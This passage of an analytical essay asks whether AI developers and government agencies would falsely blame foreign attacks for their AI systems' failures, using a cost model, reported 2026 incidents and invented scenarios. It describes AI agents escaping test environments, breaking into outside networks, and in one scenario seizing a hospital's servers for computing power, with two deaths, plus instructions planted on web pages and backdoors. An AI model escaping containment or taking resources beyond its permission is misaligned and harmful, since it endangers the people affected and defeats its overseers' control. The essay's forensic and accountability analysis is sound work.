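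If hackers can talk an agent into attacking a chemical company, as in this campaign, a developer can much more plausibly say that hackers talked its agent into attacking a hospital. The campaign also gives the public a reason to be sceptical, because Anthropic was the main source for the accusation and security researchers complained that it had not published the technical details they would need to check it.

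States can also do damage without AI. In August 2026, Ciaran Martin wrote in *Control, ownership, perspective* that Iran seemed to have come very close to cutting off water in parts of the United States with an ordinary cyberattack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage rivals' AI projects. It proposes a strategy called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which mutual fear of such attacks could keep the peace. A successful attack might look like a malfunction, as Stuxnet did. If governments adopt this strategy, people will more readily believe false claims of sabotage, and real sabotage will be harder to prove.

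On the other hand, people learned in the summer of 2026 that AI agents can break into computers with nobody directing them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped their test environments that summer. Suppose foreign states directed one in a hundred such incidents. By the earlier arithmetic, a claim of foreign attack from a developer with a strong motive to make it would raise the probability of one from 1% to only about 3%.

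Most people don't calculate like this, and many would judge the claim by what they already thought of the accused country. An American developer that blamed China would probably find believers, as the Turkish government did among its own supporters. Engineers, insurers and judges would be harder to convince, and they can do a developer more harm than the public can.

### Who could expose the story?

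In the model given earlier, a false story did less expected damage than an admission if the chance of exposure was below about 0.43. That assumed damage of 100 from an admission (A), 40 from a believed story (V) and 180 from exposure (E). V should probably be higher for an AI developer, because a company that says a foreign intelligence service took over its agents has admitted a serious security failure. Hospitals and banks may be as reluctant to buy an agent that spies can hijack as one that misbehaves by itself. If V is 80, the threshold falls to 0.20.

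The incidents of 2026 suggest that exposure often comes late. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) reports that one attempted intrusion in May became public only in September. The delay matters because, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out, early in an escape investigators can trace an agent to the laboratory that built it, but this gets harder once the agent has found its own computers to run on.

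A false accusation may still be likely to be exposed, even if the exposure comes late. A victim may call in the police before the developer decides what to say. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported its intrusion to the FBI before it knew who or what was responsible. A developer that wanted to blame a foreign state would then have to lie to federal investigators, which is a crime. American intelligence agencies might also know what the accused state's hackers had been doing that week. Rival developers might have seen the same agents probing their own systems, and would have good reason to publish what they saw.

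If developers follow the new guidance on evidence, false stories will become still harder to maintain. Four of the practices that the National Law Review lists bear on this:

- Keep the model's weights, earlier versions saved during training, and records of what the agent tried to do.
- Keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering.
- Have humans verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from outside the family under investigation.
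- Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and give their technical staff timelines and transcripts.

Together, these would let an outsider test a claim that spies had planted an instruction. The investigator would first look for the instruction in the transcript of everything the agent had read. If it was there, the investigator would run the saved model on the same task many times, with and without the instruction, and compare how often it attacked. If it attacked in 60% of runs with the instruction and 2% without it, the instruction would explain most of the behaviour. If the figures were 60% and 55%, the agent would probably have attacked anyway, even though the instruction was real.

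A dishonest developer could add the text to the transcript afterwards, so the test needs logs that the developer can't secretly edit, or a copy that someone else received at the time. A backdoor would be harder to test for, because there may be no suspicious text to delete. Investigators would have to compare the versions saved during training to find when the behaviour first appeared.

Relying on the agent's own explanation is also dangerous, as Anthropic's change of explanation in 2026 illustrates. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that an agent's fluent account of its conduct can't replace logs, network records and the accounts of the people it affected.

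But the guidance is voluntary, and a developer that planned to lie would presumably not follow it. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not address legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure. The Review suggests that companies have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. Companies can have good reasons to do this, but it would also help them conceal the true cause.

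Outside investigators are scarce too. Critics quoted by Johnson think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups and ask why they don't use established incident-response firms.

The chance of exposure therefore depends mostly on where the damage occurred. If an agent attacks another company, that company has its own logs. If the agent damages only its developer's network and nobody outside notices, the developer can stay silent and has no need to invent an intruder. The temptation to invent one is greatest when outsiders can see the failure but not its cause. For example, a popular chatbot might go offline for three days because one of the company's own agents had deleted a database, or a copy of an unreleased model might appear on a public website. The public would demand an explanation, and nearly all the evidence would be on the developer's own computers.

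### Who decides what to say

Even then, somebody has to decide to lie. At a large developer, engineers and security staff usually see the logs first. Executives telling a false story would need them to stay silent for years, even after some had moved to rival companies. Many people who work on AI safety also care a lot about whether models misbehave, and would see a false attack story as hiding the evidence they joined the company to find.

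Executives may also dislike how the government could respond to a claim of foreign attack. If a foreign intelligence service can take over a developer's agents, the government may conclude that a private company can't be trusted with its own security. It might demand to vet employees, keep foreign researchers away from the best models, or put its own officials in charge of the building. Some executives might accept this in exchange for government money and protection, or because a foreign threat is a good argument against rules that would slow them down. But most probably wouldn't want to invite this control with a lie they then had to keep up in front of those officials.

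Developers and agencies are more likely to blame a foreign attack by mistake than to invent one. An engineer who finds strange traffic doesn't know whether it comes from a foreign spy or a colleague's test. Hugging Face and RubyGems both mistook OpenAI's stray agents for a hostile attack, but neither named a country. If either had, it might have falsely accused a foreign government in good faith.

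That mistake becomes a lie only if the company later learns the truth and says nothing. This is much easier than inventing an attack, because each person only has to wait for somebody else to correct the announcement, as the FCC's staff did. The fifth premise is therefore weak if it means that executives would invent a foreign attack, but stronger if it means that they would be slow to correct a mistaken report of one.

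### Government agencies

Much of this changes when the failed system belongs to a government agency, such as a defence ministry or an intelligence service. The agency can classify the logs, so neither journalists nor victims' lawyers will see them. It can say that releasing its proof of an attack would reveal secret sources, which is sometimes true. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so part of the reporting duty would not apply either.

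Agencies also have a financial reason to blame a foreign attack. If an agency's AI system malfunctions, the legislature may cancel it, but if a foreign power attacks the system, the agency can ask for a bigger budget to defend it. This incentive is limited, because an agency whose job is to keep enemies out looks bad when one gets in.

Yet agencies don't always blame a foreign attack when they could. In August 2017, the American destroyer *John McCain* hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that the Navy at first blamed the crew, while later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's first explanation shifted blame from its equipment to its people, but accused no one abroad. When an AI system malfunctions, its human operators may also be the most convenient scapegoats.

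Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, went further and blamed its own choices. According to Eurasia Review, the institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real targets in 10 of its 122 test runs. The institute admitted that it had left the agents connected to the internet and reduced their safeguards. The institute could be frank more easily than most agencies could, because its job is to find out what dangerous agents can do and its investigators found no resulting harm.

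Fear of war is the strongest reason for an agency not to blame a foreign state. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run by the research organisation RAND. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers in a scenario where a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody told them who was responsible.

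The participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work urgently with China to stop it from spreading, but they saw that they could hardly do both. In the second half of the exercise, they learned that AI agents had acted without anyone controlling them, which meant that a government that had spent the previous week preparing to fight China would have needed its help.

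The exercises tested how officials cope with uncertainty, not whether they would lie, and the participants knew that no real lives depended on their decisions. Still, Smith and colleagues report that participants asked for better ways to trace an agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an attack. An agency that falsely blamed an enemy to protect its budget would corrupt the information its own leaders wanted most.

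The same fear can make a government call a real attack an accident. In 1916, Wilson had political reasons to treat the explosion at Black Tom as a private company's mishap. A president who wants to avoid retaliating may likewise prefer to say that a power station's software failed. So an agency's incentive to blame a foreign attack depends on whether the people speaking for it are more afraid of losing a programme or of starting a war.

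### A company's agent disables a foreign hospital network

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent on a long research task. The agent runs short of computing power, breaks into the network of a Portuguese hospital group and takes over its servers. Appointments, scans and drug records become unavailable for nine hours. Ambulances have to drive further, and two patients die. The next morning, the developer's engineers read the transcript and learn what happened, but nobody outside the company knows yet.

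The company could say that a foreign intelligence service had planted instructions on a web page that the agent read. It could then argue, though not convincingly, that it had nothing to report in California because it had neither lost control of the agent nor suffered an attack on its weights. It could also ask a court to blame the foreign service.

Four sources could prove the story wrong. The hospital group has logs of every command the agent sent. The web page has an owner, and archives may hold copies from that day. The accused state will deny the story and might produce evidence. Several of the developer's engineers have read the transcript. If each of these four has a 10% chance of exposing the story, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

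With A at 100, V at 80 and E at 180, the false story has an expected loss of 80 + 0.34 × (180 − 80), or about 114, so the company should admit the malfunction. With V at 40, the expected loss falls to about 88, and the company does better by lying. The result depends on how much sympathy a company gets for having a hijacked agent in a hospital's computers. After two deaths, it probably wouldn't get much, since people would still ask why the agent could reach the hospital. Each of the four sources might also have much more than a 10% chance of revealing the truth, because Portuguese prosecutors would be looking for it.

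If the hospitals were in Iran rather than Portugal, a US ally, Iranian officials might well suspect an American attack. The US government would then want to prove that nobody had ordered one, and the best proof would be the company's complete logs. If the company had invented a spy, it would be withholding the evidence that its own government needed.

Suppose instead that spies really had planted the instructions. The company's announcement would sound the same, and many people wouldn't believe it. Its best chance of convincing them would be to hand over the saved model and the logs and invite others to run the deletion test. It would also have to explain the enabling conditions, because even a genuine attack doesn't explain why the agent could reach a hospital or why it took nine hours to stop it.

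### A defence ministry's AI system fails during a crisis

Two neighbouring countries have moved troops to their border. At 4 a.m., the AI system that coordinates one country's air-defence radars shuts most of them down for forty minutes. A contractor had installed a software update the evening before. The defence minister has an hour to tell the president what happened.

The officer in charge of the programme approved the update, so his career is over if it caused the failure, but he is a victim if the enemy did. The logs are secret, and any inquiry will come after the crisis, perhaps under another government, so his chance of exposure is low and any damage to him would come late. All five premises therefore seem to hold for him.

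However, the cost model counts only what the officer stands to lose. An enemy that disables a country's radars is probably about to send aircraft, so a president who believes there was an attack may order a strike before dawn. The officer would then have protected his career by making war more likely, a danger that his A, V and E leave out. The minister may see that danger more clearly and tell the president that the cause is unknown.

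The officer might also be sincere. Like the navies described earlier, his ministry already has an enemy in mind, and at 4:40 a.m. it may have no ordinary explanation. The update could be one, but only if somebody remembers it and dares to mention it. A ministry could prepare by giving a team from outside the programme immediate access to the logs and a direct line to the minister.

Suppose the system had fired instead and sunk one of the neighbour's patrol ships. The ministry urgently wants the neighbour to believe that nobody ordered the attack. It could say that the system malfunctioned or that a third country hijacked it. The hijacking story has some advantage under international law, because a state may escape responsibility for an event it could neither foresee nor control. But this excuse fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk, and a ministry that armed an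 AI system knew that hackers might attack it. An honest and reasonable mistake might also excuse the state, so blaming a malfunction would not necessarily be worse.

Either way, the neighbour would want proof. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a discussion in which an expert named Meserole warned that if one state mistook another's military AI accident for aggression, the situation would be exceedingly hard to calm. The paper adds that trust suffers badly when a state can't convincingly explain such a failure or guarantee that it won't happen again. To convince the neighbour, the ministry might have to show its logs to the country it least wants to see them.

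The ministry may therefore say whatever seems most likely to prevent another shot. If a third country had hijacked the system, the ministry might still call the shot an accident to avoid a second confrontation. If the system had malfunctioned, the ministry might blame hackers to persuade the neighbour that the rest of its weapons were safe. It could make either claim almost regardless of the cause, so outsiders should infer very little from the one it makes.
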